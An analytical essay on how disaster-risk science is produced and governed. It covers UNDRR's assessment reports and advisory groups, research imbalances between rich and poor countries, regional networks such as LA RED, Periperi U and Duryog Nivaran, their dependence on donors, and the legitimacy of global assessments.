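The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) publishes its own assessment of disaster risk and helps choose the scientists who advise it. Because governments do not negotiate the text, UNDRR can publish quickly and use figures that some governments might have cut from an IPCC summary. But governments also have less reason to treat the findings as their own, and outsiders can learn much less about who wrote them. A freer choice of advisers also does not change the fact that much disaster research comes from countries where disasters kill relatively few people.

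### Reports without a plenary

Governments adopted the Sendai Framework in Japan in March 2015, and it runs until 2030. UNDRR tracks progress using governments' own reports, submitted to a system called the Sendai Monitor.

Governments may not report risks they are not used to managing. The Simon Institute, a Geneva non-profit that campaigns for more attention to risks from new technology, analysed the national reports for the Sendai Framework's midterm review in 2022 and 2023. Almost none mentioned technological risk, although the framework covers it. UNDRR had separately asked the institute to study existential risk and technology. Cabral-Ramírez, Niño-Barrero and DiBella (2025), in *Lessons from the Implementation of the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction*, reported progress in Latin America and the Caribbean after a decade, but serious difficulty in assessing the framework's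 impact.

UNDRR's main scientific publication is the Global Assessment Report, which has appeared about every two years since 2009, according to PreventionWeb's *Key publications on disaster risk*. UNDRR's staff commission it and draw on public and private research. The latest edition, *Resilience Pays* (2025), is about finance. UNDRR published it in May 2025, before a UN conference on financing for development, and UNDRR's head, Kamal Kishore, presented it as a message to that conference. The IPCC's governments, by contrast, are still arguing about the timetable for its Seventh Assessment Report (AR7).

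*Resilience Pays* estimates that disasters cost more than $2.3 trillion a year, including knock-on losses and damage to ecosystems. That is nearly ten times the direct losses in official figures. Delegates at an IPCC-style session could have spent a night debating that estimate, and some would probably have wanted it removed.

UNDRR also compares losses with GDP. In 2023, North America lost $69.57 billion, or 0.23% of its GDP, while Micronesia lost $4.3 billion, or 46.1%. Small islands benefit from this comparison without having to send anyone to defend it, but they have no vote on the text, so they cannot insist on a similar comparison in the next edition.

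The report has less authority than an IPCC summary. Governments discuss disaster policy at UNDRR's Global Platform, which drew more than 3,600 participants from 165 countries in June 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 2–6 June 2025*, 2025), but they do not approve the report there. A finance minister can therefore dismiss its figures as the view of a UN office. The report estimates that each dollar spent on disaster risk reduction saves an average of $15 in later recovery costs. The estimate may be right, but UNDRR exists to promote this spending, so a sceptical minister will want to know who checked it.

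### How UNDRR picks its advisers

UNDRR has a global science and technology advisory group and has set up similar groups in its regions. The global group's terms of reference (UNISDR 2018, as the office was then called) allow up to 21 members, who serve for two years and can be reappointed once. The office announces a call for interest, and a committee of the group's chairs, the head of the office and office staff then chooses the members.

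Governments have no formal role in selecting members, so scientists can apply even if their ministry is unresponsive. An unresponsive ministry is one of the main obstacles to joining the IPCC. But members are supposed to represent institutions that belong to UNDRR's science partnership, so a scientist at a small university outside it may have little chance.

The rules on geography are weak. Membership should have an "appropriate" balance of regions, genders and ages, but there is no minimum for developing countries. Each regional group should nominate two or three people, and at least one member per region should sit on the global group. UNDRR works through five regions, so this guarantees only five of the 21 seats. The member for Africa would come from a developing country, but the Asia-Pacific seat could go to someone from Japan or Australia. The IPCC's minimum for each chapter is modest,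 but it applies specifically to developing countries.

Members are unpaid, though they may get travel money if any is available. The office expects them to help raise funds for their own working groups, which is much easier for a professor at a large institute with a grants office than for one who teaches full time in Malawi. The terms deal better with inactive members, who were also a problem for the IPCC in AR6. The chairs can declare an inactive member's seat vacant, and the group's members and the office then choose a replacement.

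The group gives advice, reviews UNDRR's science roadmap, runs a few working groups and reports once a year. UNDRR's *Science and Technology Action Group* says the group pays particular attention to the needs of developing countries. The page also lists the recommendations of the group's 2013 report, including one to give science a key place in the agreement that became the Sendai Framework. Governments wrote science into the framework and asked for the group's support by name, but that does not prove that the report persuaded them.

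The group is not very independent. Its members have to advocate for the Sendai Framework, so the group would find it awkward to report that the framework was failing. Members can publish freely under their own names, but anything they publish in the group's name needs approval from the chair and the office. The terms also do not require UNDRR to publish the group's advice or explain why it rejected any of it, whereas the IPCC publishes every review comment and the authors' replies.

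It is also hard to tell who takes part. The office appointed 21 members in 2017, but IRDR's *Prof. Rajib Shaw and Prof. Ailsa Holloway are comfirmed as UNISDR STAG* (2017) names only the two with ties to IRDR, an international research programme on disaster risk. UNDRR itself is the official author of its *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2025* (2025), the full version of *Resilience Pays*. IRDR lists five people from its own circle on that report's advisory board, including Shuaib Lwasa, a Ugandan urban researcher, and Allan Lavell, who has long worked in Costa Rica. It also names two people who wrote case studies. Some researchers from outside the richest countries therefore had a role, but IRDR's selection doesn't show the balance of the whole board. The IPCC lists each author's citizenship and workplace, and UNDRR could easily do the same for its advisers and contributors.

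### Where disasters kill and who studies them

Natural hazards killed about 1.35 million people between 1996 and 2015, the overwhelming majority in low- and middle-income countries, according to PreventionWeb's *Poverty & Death*. Yet Gaillard and Peek (2019), in *Disaster-zone research needs a code of conduct*, report that authors based in OECD countries led 84% of the articles in *Disasters*, the field's flagship journal, between 1977 and 2017. Over the same period, 93% of the people who died in large disasters lived outside the OECD.

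The second figure is less striking given that more than four fifths of the world's people live outside the OECD. The first is harder to dismiss, although it comes from a single English-language journal and counts only lead authors, so it misses local co-authors.

A broader count, by the publisher Elsevier, covered about 27,300 papers on disasters from 2012 to 2016. A country's output of papers followed its economic losses more closely than its deaths, according to Times Higher Education's *Research into disasters 'heavily skewed towards richest countries'*. Citing the same analysis, Asia Times reported that Haiti, which had the highest death toll relative to its population, had only 42 recent papers, and Myanmar, which had the second highest, had nine. But the Chinese Academy of Sciences published more than any other institution, followed by the University of Tokyo, and the first institution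 from outside Asia came tenth. China and other countries with a lot of property at risk and a large research system study disasters heavily, but Haiti and Myanmar have neither.

Adjusting for income changes the ranking again. *A bibliometric analysis of health-related literature on natural disasters* (Sweileh, 2019) covers 9,073 publications from 1900 to 2017. India, China and the United States ranked highest after he adjusted for GDP per head. This method favours populous countries with low incomes, so India's position partly reflects its size.

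The newest count, *A Computational Map of the Disaster Mental Health Research Landscape* (Shapouri and Soleymani, 2026), covers only mental health. Shapouri and Soleymani used a language model to sort 5,614 articles from a May 2026 search of a biomedical database. They recorded where the people in each study lived, which can differ from where the researchers work. The United States accounted for 18.5% of the articles, Japan for 8.2% and China for 7.5%, and no other country reached 4%. These three countries account for nearly half of the articles that had participants and a clear location. The model agreed with a human reader about 96% of the time, but this check covered only 15 articles.

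Most poor countries therefore seem to get little research, either from outsiders or from their own scientists. The exceptions are usually famous disasters. Gaillard and Peek point out that many researchers studied damaged infrastructure and shelters after the 2015 earthquake in Nepal. Hundreds of villages in the west of the country cope with floods and landslides every year but get almost no outside attention.

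### The manifesto and the proposed code

When outside researchers arrive after a disaster, they often dominate the research. Authors based in Haiti led fewer than 5% of the publications on its 2010 earthquake, while US researchers wrote more than 90% of the articles on Hurricane Katrina. Haiti had few disaster researchers, and the earthquake wrecked much of its university system, so outsiders were bound to write a large share. But Gaillard and Peek describe habits that make the imbalance worse. Foreign scientists hire local ones as translators or assistants and give them little say over the research questions, even when the local scientists can see that the questions are wrong. After a typhoon hit Tacloban in the Philippines in 2013, researchers overwhelmed survivors with questionnaires while the survivors were still looking for housing and food.

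Gaillard and Gomez (2015), in *Post-disaster research*, had already compared this behaviour to a gold rush, and called themselves "former gold rushers". In 2019 they and 23 other main signatories launched a manifesto, *Power, Prestige & Forgotten Values*, on Radix, a website for disaster researchers. They want local researchers to lead any project on risks or disasters in their own area, and outsiders to come only when needed. They also ask for more local funding and more publication in languages other than English.

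Most of the main signatories were outsiders themselves. Nine of the 25 (36%) worked in Africa, Latin America or Asia outside Japan, a slightly lower share than among AR7 authors. The rest worked in countries such as Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Their criticism could still be right, and researchers with secure jobs in rich countries can criticise funders without much risk. But local researchers might have put other demands first, such as salaries. *Guest editorial* (Yadav, Lassa and colleagues, 2022) reports that the manifesto later drew support from 575 scholars in 63 countries.

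In November 2019, Gaillard and Peek made a more practical proposal, asking UNDRR to put forward a code of conduct that researchers would write. Under it, researchers would agree with affected people on what needed studying, respect local expertise, and coordinate their visits to avoid overwhelming survivors and officials.

Some governments already had stricter rules. Indonesia requires foreign scientists to get a special visa, submit their plans in advance and work with an Indonesian partner. Offenders can go to prison. Dozens of researchers could not enter the country after the 2018 earthquake and tsunami on Sulawesi. New Zealand, a rich country, temporarily stopped social-science research after the 2011 Christchurch earthquake.

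In *Disaster-zone research*, a letter to *Nature*, Kendra and Wachtendorf (2020) replied that the field did not need a customised code. Gaillard and Peek had acknowledged the main worry about strict controls, that they can stop researchers from collecting data that could save lives. Research after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, for example, led to better warnings and emergency plans, even though many survivors resented the researchers. Gaillard and Peek later explained, in *Towards a code of conduct for ethical post-disaster research*, that they wanted shared principles without extra regulation. That answers part of the objection, but their original article had suggested that UNDRR help implement the code, and a code that nobody enforces may change little.

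A sensible code would set different rules for different kinds of evidence. Watermarks and damaged buildings can disappear within weeks, so engineers have good reason to hurry, but most long interviews with survivors can wait. National visa rules do not make this distinction. They also give power to governments, whose interests can differ from those of local scientists. A requirement to include an Indonesian partner can secure an Indonesian geologist a proper role in a project, but the same permit system could let a ministry keep out people who want to study why its warnings failed.

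The manifesto has more clearly changed what researchers discuss than how they work. Yadav and colleagues edited a special issue of 11 articles in response to it, and a Latin American journal published 14 articles in Spanish. The manifesto's supporters translated it into ten languages and followed it with an accord that lists questions for researchers to ask before starting a project, such as who decides that the research is needed. UNDRR does not appear to have issued a code, and nobody seems to have repeated the count of lead authors in *Disasters* for the years since 2017.

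Gaillard and Peek describe a scheme that could help without any new rules. A network of social scientists, funded by the US National Science Foundation, has mapped hazard and disaster researchers around the world so that outsiders can find local colleagues quickly after an event. Outsiders can then no longer claim that they had no time to look. But the map can only list people who already have research jobs, and a country with nine papers in the field will have few of them.

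## Regional disaster-risk research networks in Latin America, Africa and Asia

Appointing a scientist from Honduras to a global panel adds one person's knowledge for a few years, but most of the research that person assesses still addresses questions chosen by people elsewhere. Since the 1990s, disaster researchers in Latin America, Africa and South Asia have tried building their own institutions, where they can decide what to study, train people in the region and keep data that nobody else collects. The best-known are LA RED in Latin America, Periperi U among African universities and Duryog Nivaran in South Asia. They have created degrees, courses and a database that the UN adopted, none of which would have come from a few more seats on UNDRR's advisory groups. But foreign donors have paid for most of this work, and some of it has stopped when a grant ended.

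### LA RED and the social causes of disasters

LA RED, the Network for Social Studies on Disaster Prevention in Latin America, began in 1992, when 16 people met in Puerto Limón, Costa Rica. Natural scientists and engineers dominated disaster research at the time and mostly studied the consequences of major disasters. The founders were more interested in why people were living in danger. They gave their answer in the title of a 1993 book, *Los desastres no son naturales* ("Disasters are not natural"). Although earthquakes are natural, whose house collapses depends on poverty, land prices and poor construction.

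LA RED's members could compare countries, which few of them could have done alone. The network's *Estado, Sociedad y Gestión de los Desastres en América Latina* (1996) compared how eight countries, from Mexico to Peru, had set up and run their national disaster agencies. Britain's aid ministry, the European Union's humanitarian office and a Canadian research agency supported the project. Latin Americans designed and carried out the study, so foreign funding did not stop them from asking their own questions, though it is impossible to know which other questions they dropped because no donor would pay.

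Gellert-de Pinto, in *El cambio de paradigma*, credits LA RED with an important part in the region's shift from responding to disasters to managing risk beforehand. This is plausible, but governments were also pushed that way in the 1990s by a UN decade on disaster reduction and by Hurricane Mitch, which devastated Honduras and Nicaragua in 1998. Cabral-Ramírez and colleagues also consider regional networks central to disaster policy in Latin America, but they base this on a review of what the networks have done. Nobody seems to have counted all of LA RED's output or tested what governments would have done without it.

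### DesInventar and the small disasters

LA RED's most lasting product is DesInventar, a disaster database its members began developing in 1994. It combines a method for recording disasters with free software for storing the records. The members suspected that small and medium disasters did a great deal of damage that was missing from international statistics.

Compilers, who may work for a university, a charity or a government agency, search newspapers and official reports, often going back to 1970 or earlier. They record every event that did any damage, even a landslide that wrecked two houses, and fill in a separate record for each municipality affected. Each record gives the date, place, type of hazard, source and losses, such as deaths, injuries, houses destroyed or damaged, and crop losses.

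EM-DAT, the best-known global disaster database, is run by a research centre at the University of Louvain in Belgium. It includes a disaster only if at least 10 people died, at least 100 were affected, or the government declared an emergency or asked for international help. It normally makes one entry per country for each disaster, however many towns were hit.

If a storm killed 12 people across 30 municipalities, EM-DAT would have one record and DesInventar 30, but both would show 12 deaths. If 30 separate landslides in a year each killed one person and affected a few families, DesInventar would have 30 records and 30 deaths, while EM-DAT would probably have no record of them.

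According to a 2012 World Bank study, compilers had recorded more than 28,000 disaster events in Colombia between 1970 and 2011. EM-DAT's entries for the same years number only in the low hundreds. This ratio of about a hundred to one exaggerates how much EM-DAT misses, because many of the 28,000 records describe the same flood in neighbouring municipalities. The death totals are much closer. Both databases include the 1985 eruption that buried the town of Armero, which alone killed more than 20,000 people.

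UNDRR's first Global Assessment Report, in 2009, used records of this kind from 12 Asian and Latin American countries. In those records, 0.7% of the loss reports accounted for 84% of the deaths and 75% of the destroyed houses. Smaller events accounted for about half of the houses damaged but not destroyed. The records therefore do not support the idea that small disasters kill the most people. They are more useful for showing where losses recur, which a mayor needs to know when deciding where to build drains and which national totals do not show.

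The records also have weaknesses. Newspapers report more from cities than from remote villages, and they report more now than in 1970, so a rise in records may partly reflect better coverage. Compilers in some countries also search more thoroughly than those in others. A threshold like EM-DAT's makes countries easier to compare, because journalists and officials rarely overlook a disaster that kills hundreds of people.

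The UN adopted DesInventar in stages. The UN Development Programme helped Asian countries build national databases, particularly after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. UNDRR then used these databases in its global reports, which by 2015 drew on records from more than 80 countries and territories. UNDRR also adapted the software so that governments could record losses for the Sendai Framework, and has since worked with other UN agencies on a successor.

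Andrew Maskrey, one of LA RED's founders, helped carry the idea into the UN, where he later worked and led the first Global Assessment Reports. Governments also had practical reasons to adopt DesInventar, since it was free, it worked with the sources they had, and the Sendai Framework required them to report their losses. A book on the social causes of disasters could be just as good without giving officials anything they could use in their daily work.

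### Degrees and courses at African universities

Periperi U (Partners Enhancing Resilience for People Exposed to Risks) set out to make disaster risk a normal university subject in Africa. It began in 2006 with four universities. Stellenbosch University, which provides the secretariat, now lists twelve universities in twelve countries, from Algeria to Madagascar. The disaster office of USAID, the American aid agency, funded the network from the start.

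The best evidence on any of the networks comes from Ofir and Mentz (2015), in *Periperi U Phase III Summative Evaluation*. Their evaluation covers the phase that began in July 2011, with data up to February 2015, and compares it with the phase before:

| Output | Phase II | Phase III to February 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Short courses held | 47 | 58 |
| People on short courses | 1,572 | 1,447 |
| Publications | 30 | 88 |

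By 2015 the partners had also set up 12 academic programmes and 13 modules within other degrees. Some 593 students had registered during the phase, 305 of them for master's degrees or doctorates. Fewer will have graduated, because many had trouble paying, and some graduates could not find a job in the field.

The figures are rough. Periperi U itself reported 870 registered students and 94 publications for 2011 to 2014, a shorter period. It may have counted students who took a single module as part of another degree. Much of the growth in publications came from two universities with strong public health departments, Moi in Kenya and Makerere in Uganda, and not all of their papers were about disaster risk. Other researchers seldom cited the partners' work.

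Ofir and Mentz were enthusiastic about the consortium as a whole. They and their colleagues consulted 228 people who had dealt with it, including officials and aid workers, and nearly all thought its work was valuable. Many said they had used what they learned on a course. But the evaluators found only a few limited examples of the partners' research informing policy or practice, and recommended a more intensive study.

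People who chose to attend a course and then agreed to talk about it are likely to view it favourably. The evaluation also had no comparison group, such as similar universities that never joined the consortium. Some of those universities may also have started disaster degrees in those years, since governments had agreed on a global plan on disasters in 2005 and demand for trained staff was growing. The Stellenbosch unit that ran the consortium produced the other evaluation of the same phase, *Periperi U* (Holloway, Chasi and colleagues, 2016).

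Still, these universities probably would not have started 12 programmes without Periperi U. The partners used 97 of their own staff, from about 60 fields, and brought in 55 outside specialists. Most of the home universities also contributed buildings, administration and staff time. The academics could fit courses to local needs, so Makerere taught disaster management as part of public health, while others built on engineering or geography.

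The twelve members did not share the work evenly. Three universities, Stellenbosch, Bahir Dar in Ethiopia and Ardhi in Tanzania, held nearly half of the short courses. French- and Portuguese-speaking partners found it harder to collaborate and share materials. USAID sent the money to Stellenbosch, which passed it on to the partners, and delays along the way held up activities, especially in 2014. Stellenbosch had the staff to manage a large American grant, which was a good reason to make it the hub, but this arrangement left the other eleven universities relying on one overstretched office.

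The grant did not pay for master's students, doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. This was a serious gap, because they do much of the research at any university and their supervisors were already short of time. A network that trains officials well but cannot fund doctorates will produce few of the publications that assessments such as the IPCC's rely on.

Periperi U later reported 1,086 students and an electronic library of 3,000 items. It also shipped 180 kilograms of textbooks to 11 universities, which suggests that their own libraries had lacked them. *USAID awards $4.1 million to African universities for disaster risk management* (Rippenaar-Moses, 2017) reports that USAID then gave the consortium another $4.1 million, with a target of training 8,000 people by 2019. The target was ambitious, since the consortium had trained fewer than 1,500 people through its short courses in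 almost four years.

### Duryog Nivaran and its members

Duryog Nivaran, by contrast, consists mostly of charities and local groups, with a few research bodies. It was founded in the mid-1990s to help organisations in South Asia learn from one another across borders, and has about 25 members in Bangladesh, India, Nepal, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. They include the Dalit Women Rights Forum in Nepal and several small organisations in Pakistan's Sindh province, few of which would have a candidate for an IPCC author team.

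These groups can reach people whom outside researchers often miss. Duryog Nivaran's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes seven small projects that the network funded through its members and partners. In Sindh, the Hari Welfare Association worked with 12 women-led unions of rural workers after the 2022 floods and drew up a district disaster plan in Sindhi. In India, another member surveyed 150 small business owners in five urban areas about extreme heat, which causes losses that official disaster figures often leave out. Of these owners, 52.7% reported illness from heat and 95.3% said they had lost income because of climate events.

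The survey is a useful first look but a weak basis for wider claims. Its sample is small and includes people who had received money from a fund to help them adapt, so they may not be typical.

Most of the network's output is training, advocacy and meetings. It trained government officials from the Maldives, who produced a draft plan on gender and disaster risk, and it collected 170 pledges on gender equality at UNDRR's Global Platform in June 2025. These are measures of activity rather than effect, since pledges are easy to sign and the report does not record whether anyone kept one. Duryog Nivaran does not seem to have had an outside evaluation like Periperi U's.

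According to its published accounts, the network received 94.3 million Sri Lankan rupees (roughly $300,000) in the year to March 2026, 93% of it from donors. The year before, donors supplied practically all of its income. Most of the network's activities came under a single project led by the International Rescue Committee, a large aid organisation based in New York. Its reserves of 20.3 million rupees would cover less than three months of spending at the current rate.

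Duryog Nivaran has also relied on a British charity, Practical Action, for much of its life. A directory entry from James Madison University lists the network's secretariat at the charity's regional office in Colombo. The network now gives its address as care of Janathakshan, a Sri Lankan member organisation in the same street. Its chair used to run Practical Action in South Asia, and the charity's current director for Asia sits on its seven-member steering committee. Under its earlier name, the Intermediate Technology Development Group, the charity also co-published LA RED's study of disaster agencies. Such support can keep a small network running between grants, but it gives one foreign organisation unusual influence over how regional networks develop.

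### The international centres of excellence

International science bodies and the UN's disaster office set up the Integrated Research on Disaster Risk programme (IRDR), which has its main office in Beijing. It names existing institutes around the world as international centres of excellence, which are supposed to support the programme's own projects. Their staff may do excellent work on local problems, but the common agenda comes from outside their region.

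In 2015 Periperi U became one of these centres, for risk education and learning. The title came after almost a decade of work, so the degrees and courses that earned it cannot be credited to the programme. The title may have helped the consortium get noticed. Periperi U and an Asian university network designed and chaired a public session at the UN's disaster conference in Sendai that year. Periperi U's director, Ailsa Holloway, told IRDR that the consortium's presence there signalled a "sea-change in the international visibility of Africa's universities".

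This model is cheap and quick because nobody has to build a new institute, but only places that already have a strong group can get the title. It would have been little use to Bahir Dar in 2006, when the new department there needed staff and a curriculum. The programme was still active in late 2026, when IRDR advertised the 19th session of a webinar series run by another of its centres. No one has published a comparison of how the centres performed before and after they joined.

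### When the grants end

The evaluators Ofir and Mentz warned in 2015 that depending on a single funder was among the most serious threats to the Periperi U consortium. At least six of its universities relied on outside grants to pay staff. If the money stopped, the evaluators expected some activities to continue at individual universities, but not the consortium's joint work or the courses taught by grant-funded staff.

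One partner had already shown that some teaching could continue without American money. The University of Antananarivo in Madagascar took part "completely unfunded by USAID", according to an IRDR report from early in the third phase. Yet it was one of only two partners to hold a short course every year, and it doubled its number of participants. It still benefited from colleagues and materials that USAID funded elsewhere, so its example doesn't prove that the whole network could have managed without USAID.

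Periperi U found other partners, including the World Bank, with which it ran a month-long online course for 45 people from southern Africa in 2021 (Gabier, 2021, *PERIPERIi U teaches and talks about disaster risk reduction*). But USAID remained important. From 2022 the consortium helped to run the Climate Adaptation Research Program, which gave grants and training to early-career researchers. Thirty African scholars met at Stellenbosch in October 2024 to plan their projects, and Stellenbosch University (2024) announced that the programme would last until 2028.

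The programme ended in April 2025, after the Trump administration cancelled most American foreign aid. The International Resilience Lab (2026), which managed it from the University of Arizona, reports that it had to cancel nearly 100 research projects in two dozen countries. The projects involved about 200 researchers, most of them early in their careers. About $5.4 million of the $7 million grant was unspent. The projects were in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, but a decision in Washington could stop all of them at once because the grant belonged to an American university.

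The US funding cuts affected more than one programme. By June 2025, Stellenbosch and the University of Cape Town were both drawing up contingency plans, according to Daniels (2025) in *Universities seek contingency plans amid US funding cuts*. Cape Town alone expected to lose more than 437 million rand (about $24 million) in research funding within a year if the United States ended all its current grants.

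Stellenbosch has since found European support for a similar scheme. Stellenbosch University's *PERI-ACE* describes funding for at least 40 African students, trainees and staff to study or work at another African university, with disaster risk as one of four themes. Applications were open until September 2026. The scheme pays for master's and doctoral students, whom the old USAID grant left out. But only two of its six core universities, Stellenbosch and Ardhi, are members of Periperi U. Stellenbosch has replaced some of its lost income, but most of its former partners will have to look for other funding. It is unclear how much the twelve universities still work together.

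Duryog Nivaran fared better. Its income rose by 64% in the year after the cuts, although its chair wrote that funding was getting tighter around the world. The increase came mostly from donors, so the network has grown without becoming much more financially secure. If the project led by the International Rescue Committee ended without a replacement, Duryog Nivaran would probably keep its members and name but lose most of its staff. Some of LA RED's founders are still prominent, but it is uncertain how much the network does as a group in 2026.

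Master's programmes seem to last longest, because once a university has approved one it can pay for the teaching from fees and its ordinary budget. A database can also outlive its founders if governments take it over, as they did with DesInventar. Short courses, exchange visits and secretariats are much more fragile. Donors who want a network to last could start by paying for permanent teaching posts, with the university taking over a larger share each year, and by keeping enough money in reserve to let students finish.

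### Reaching the global reports

Even productive networks can have little effect on what the rest of the world reads. The 2003 second edition of *At Risk*, one of the most influential books on disasters, lists more than 1,400 works in its bibliography. Only 14 were by Latin American authors, and only three were in Spanish, although researchers in the region had published hundreds of texts in the previous decade. *At Risk* was written by experts who knew LA RED well, and it generously acknowledges the network's contribution. If sympathetic experts cited so little of this work, assessment authors who are short of time and can't read Spanish are unlikely to cite more.

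Publishing in English would help, but it would make the work less useful to the mayors and civil servants it was written for. The Sindhi disaster plan is valuable largely because people in the district can read it. Networks could publish English summaries of their main findings, which would also satisfy the IPCC's rule on sources in other languages, but few project grants pay for translation.

So far, the link between regional networks and global bodies has often been an individual, such as Holloway on UNDRR's global advisory group or Allan Lavell, another of LA RED's founders, on the advisory board of UNDRR's 2025 report. Regional networks can evidently give researchers enough experience and standing to reach global bodies, though Holloway and Lavell both already had long careers. These links are also lost when such people retire, unless the networks have trained successors whom the UN knows.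 DesInventar avoids this problem because anyone writing a global report can use its records without having met the people who compiled them.

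## Representation and expertise as sources of legitimacy

People who want more developing-country authors in global assessments usually expect that governments will accept the reports more readily and that the reports will improve. Field studies in India and Brazil only partly support the first expectation. A shortage of local experts weakened the reports' influence, but appointing local experts did not by itself remove distrust. There is even less evidence on whether the reports improve. Reserving places for underrepresented countries can also exclude better-qualified people, though how often this happens depends on how well publication records reflect the knowledge a chapter team needs.

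### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) examines why decision makers ignore so much research that scientists consider good. It draws on studies of water management, fisheries, crop breeding and forecasts of El Niño, the Pacific warming that disrupts weather around the world. It argues that information needs to be credible, salient and legitimate. Information is credible if people find it scientifically plausible and technically adequate, salient if it bears on a choice they face and reaches them in time, and legitimate if they think the process behind it was fair and took account of their values and circumstances. A shorter journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), made the argument widely known.

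Each audience judges all three for itself, so a farmer in Zimbabwe and a member of the US Congress can disagree about the same forecast. Most people cannot check the science themselves, so they often judge its credibility by who took part and which organisations were involved. An author list can therefore affect credibility as well as legitimacy.

Cash and colleagues think information tends to fail if its audience finds it too weak in salience, credibility or legitimacy. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995 was a large scientific effort, but the governments it was meant for had little interest in its questions. One scientist who took part said it "sank like a lead balloon". *From science to policy* (Cash and Clark, 2001) reports that the assessment did not influence the political agenda, that countries did not use it as a source-book, and that some developing countries were hostile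 to it.

Protecting one quality can damage the others. Scientists at CIMMYT, the international maize and wheat research centre in Mexico, studied what had gone wrong in conventional crop breeding. Breeders had kept farmers out because they feared losing control over field trials, which must follow a standard method to produce comparable results. Other scientists found the results credible, but the crops did not suit local conditions and lacked the taste and storage life that farmers wanted. Nobody had consulted the farmers, who did not see the process as legitimate. CIMMYT then began testing ways to involve them, which risked making the trials less uniform. In 2002 it was too early to tell how well this worked.

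If governments help pick an assessment's authors, they may be more willing to accept the report, but scientists may suspect that politics influenced it. Other choices of authors can improve an assessment in several ways at once. Cash and colleagues give the example of adding developing-country scientists to an assessment dominated by northern scientists, which could bring in missing knowledge, raise more relevant questions and give more countries a sense of ownership.

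However, Cash and colleagues don't say where the thresholds are, only that they exist. When an assessment fails, one can nearly always find some quality that fell short. Their account is useful for planning an assessment, but organisers can't use it to work out how many authors they need from which countries.

### Three reasons for choosing diverse authors

Standring and Lidskog's *(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?* separates the reasons people give for wanting diverse authors. The instrumental reason is that diversity makes readers more likely to accept the report. One interviewee said six well-chosen white European men could write a very good report on any aspect of climate change, but it would have only "a fraction of the impact".

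A team with wider experience writes a better report, which is the substantive reason for broad representation. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, noted that the IPCC considers geography when selecting authors for a similar reason, so that its reports are not biased towards one country's perspective.

Standring and Lidskog call the third reason co-productive, and much of it is capacity building. Authors gain skills and contacts, and the IPCC has more people who can work on future assessments. One interviewee said that IPCC authors get to know international networks, and that belonging to a network is the best predictor of publishing in prominent journals.

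Each reason needs different evidence. To test the instrumental reason, researchers could show officials the same finding with different author lists and ask how much they trust it. They could also check whether governments use the reports more after their own scientists join. Standring and Lidskog's interviews are weaker evidence because most interviewees had written IPCC reports or helped run the process, so they could only say how they thought the reports' readers would react.

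Testing the substantive reason would require comparing errors and omissions in similar chapters written by different mixes of authors, which existing studies of IPCC content don't do. A fisheries case shows more clearly how a narrow process can miss something important. Before the cod stocks off Newfoundland and Labrador collapsed, official assessments used catch rates from the offshore fleet, whose operators claimed that the stock was healthy. Inshore fishermen saw their catches falling, but the scientists had no method for including their observations. Cash and colleagues treat the fishermen's complaint mainly as one about fairness, but the fishermen also had information that the assessment needed. A climate scientist who joins a chapter team may not bring information the team lacks, since authors mostly assess papers that anyone with a good library can read.

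To assess capacity building, the IPCC could track the careers of its authors and of nominees who narrowly missed selection, since it already has the names of both groups. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell whether joining a network helps people publish or whether networks invite people who already publish well.

Different reasons for broadening authorship can also favour different candidates. A government that wants its nationals on the author list may be content with a famous one who works abroad. Capacity building favours a younger scientist who still works in their home country, even if that person needs more help and contributes less to the current report. If the aim is a better report, the place should go to whoever knows a region or literature that the rest of the team does not, regardless of nationality. Selectors who ask only for "diversity" do not specify which of these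 candidates they want.

### Trust in India and Brazil

India was one of the first developing countries where researchers studied how global environmental assessments affect policy. In *Big Science, Small Impacts -- in the South?*, the political scientist Frank Biermann found that bodies such as the IPCC had some influence there, but not much. He gave several reasons: global environmental problems were low on the national agenda, India had little independent capacity to research them, and few southern experts took part in the assessments.

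If Biermann was right, more Indian authors would have removed only one of these obstacles. He also wanted assessments to pay more attention to the social and economic conditions of developing countries, and he wanted donors to invest in research there. He preferred continuing bodies like the IPCC, which can adapt, to one-off efforts like the Global Biodiversity Assessment.

India's place in the IPCC has since grown, and an Indian, Rajendra Pachauri, chaired it from 2002 to 2015. Having an Indian chair did not protect the IPCC from criticism in India. In October 2009 India's environment ministry set up a network of Indian institutions to assess climate change in the country. After the error about Himalayan glaciers became public, the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, said that India could not rely on the IPCC alone.

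*Brazilian Climate Epistemers' Multiple Epistemes*, by the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, notes that the IPCC stresses how many scientists and countries contribute to its reports. The IPCC's leaders do this partly because they expect governments to reject assessments in which their own scientists had no part. Lahsen's interviews with climate scientists and officials in Brazil only partly support this expectation, because she found that participation did not by itself remove distrust. Some officials suspected that northern interests had shaped the science. Their distrust could extend to Brazil's own climate scientists, many of whom had trained abroad and worked closely with American and European colleagues.

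This is a serious problem for the instrumental reason. The scientists the IPCC can most easily appoint have foreign doctorates and well-known co-authors, and a suspicious ministry may trust them least. A later report on Brazil, *The role of unstated mistrust and disparities in scientific capacity* (2006), links trust to geopolitics and culture as well as to scientific resources. Resources probably matter a great deal, because a government without people who can test a climate model has to rely on someone else's judgment of it. Unstated distrust is also hard to measure, since a delegate may approve a summary while still believing that it serves other countries' interests.

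Brazil created a national panel on climate change in 2009, the same year as India's network. National assessments like theirs probably reflect both some distrust and a country's new ability to study its own regions in more detail than a global report allows.

The studies of India and Brazil are fairly old and rely on interviews, so they cannot isolate the effect of authorship. Governments' recent behaviour is not much clearer evidence. CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion* reports that China, India, Saudi Arabia and Kenya resisted the proposed AR7 timetable partly by pointing to alleged institutional biases. Yet Tandon found record representation of southern institutions in that assessment cycle. Some of these governments had other reasons to want a delay, so their complaints are poor evidence of how far they trust the authors. The United States has had more IPCC authors than any other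 country and has still left. Where governments accept a report, their line-by-line approval of its summary may matter more than who wrote it.

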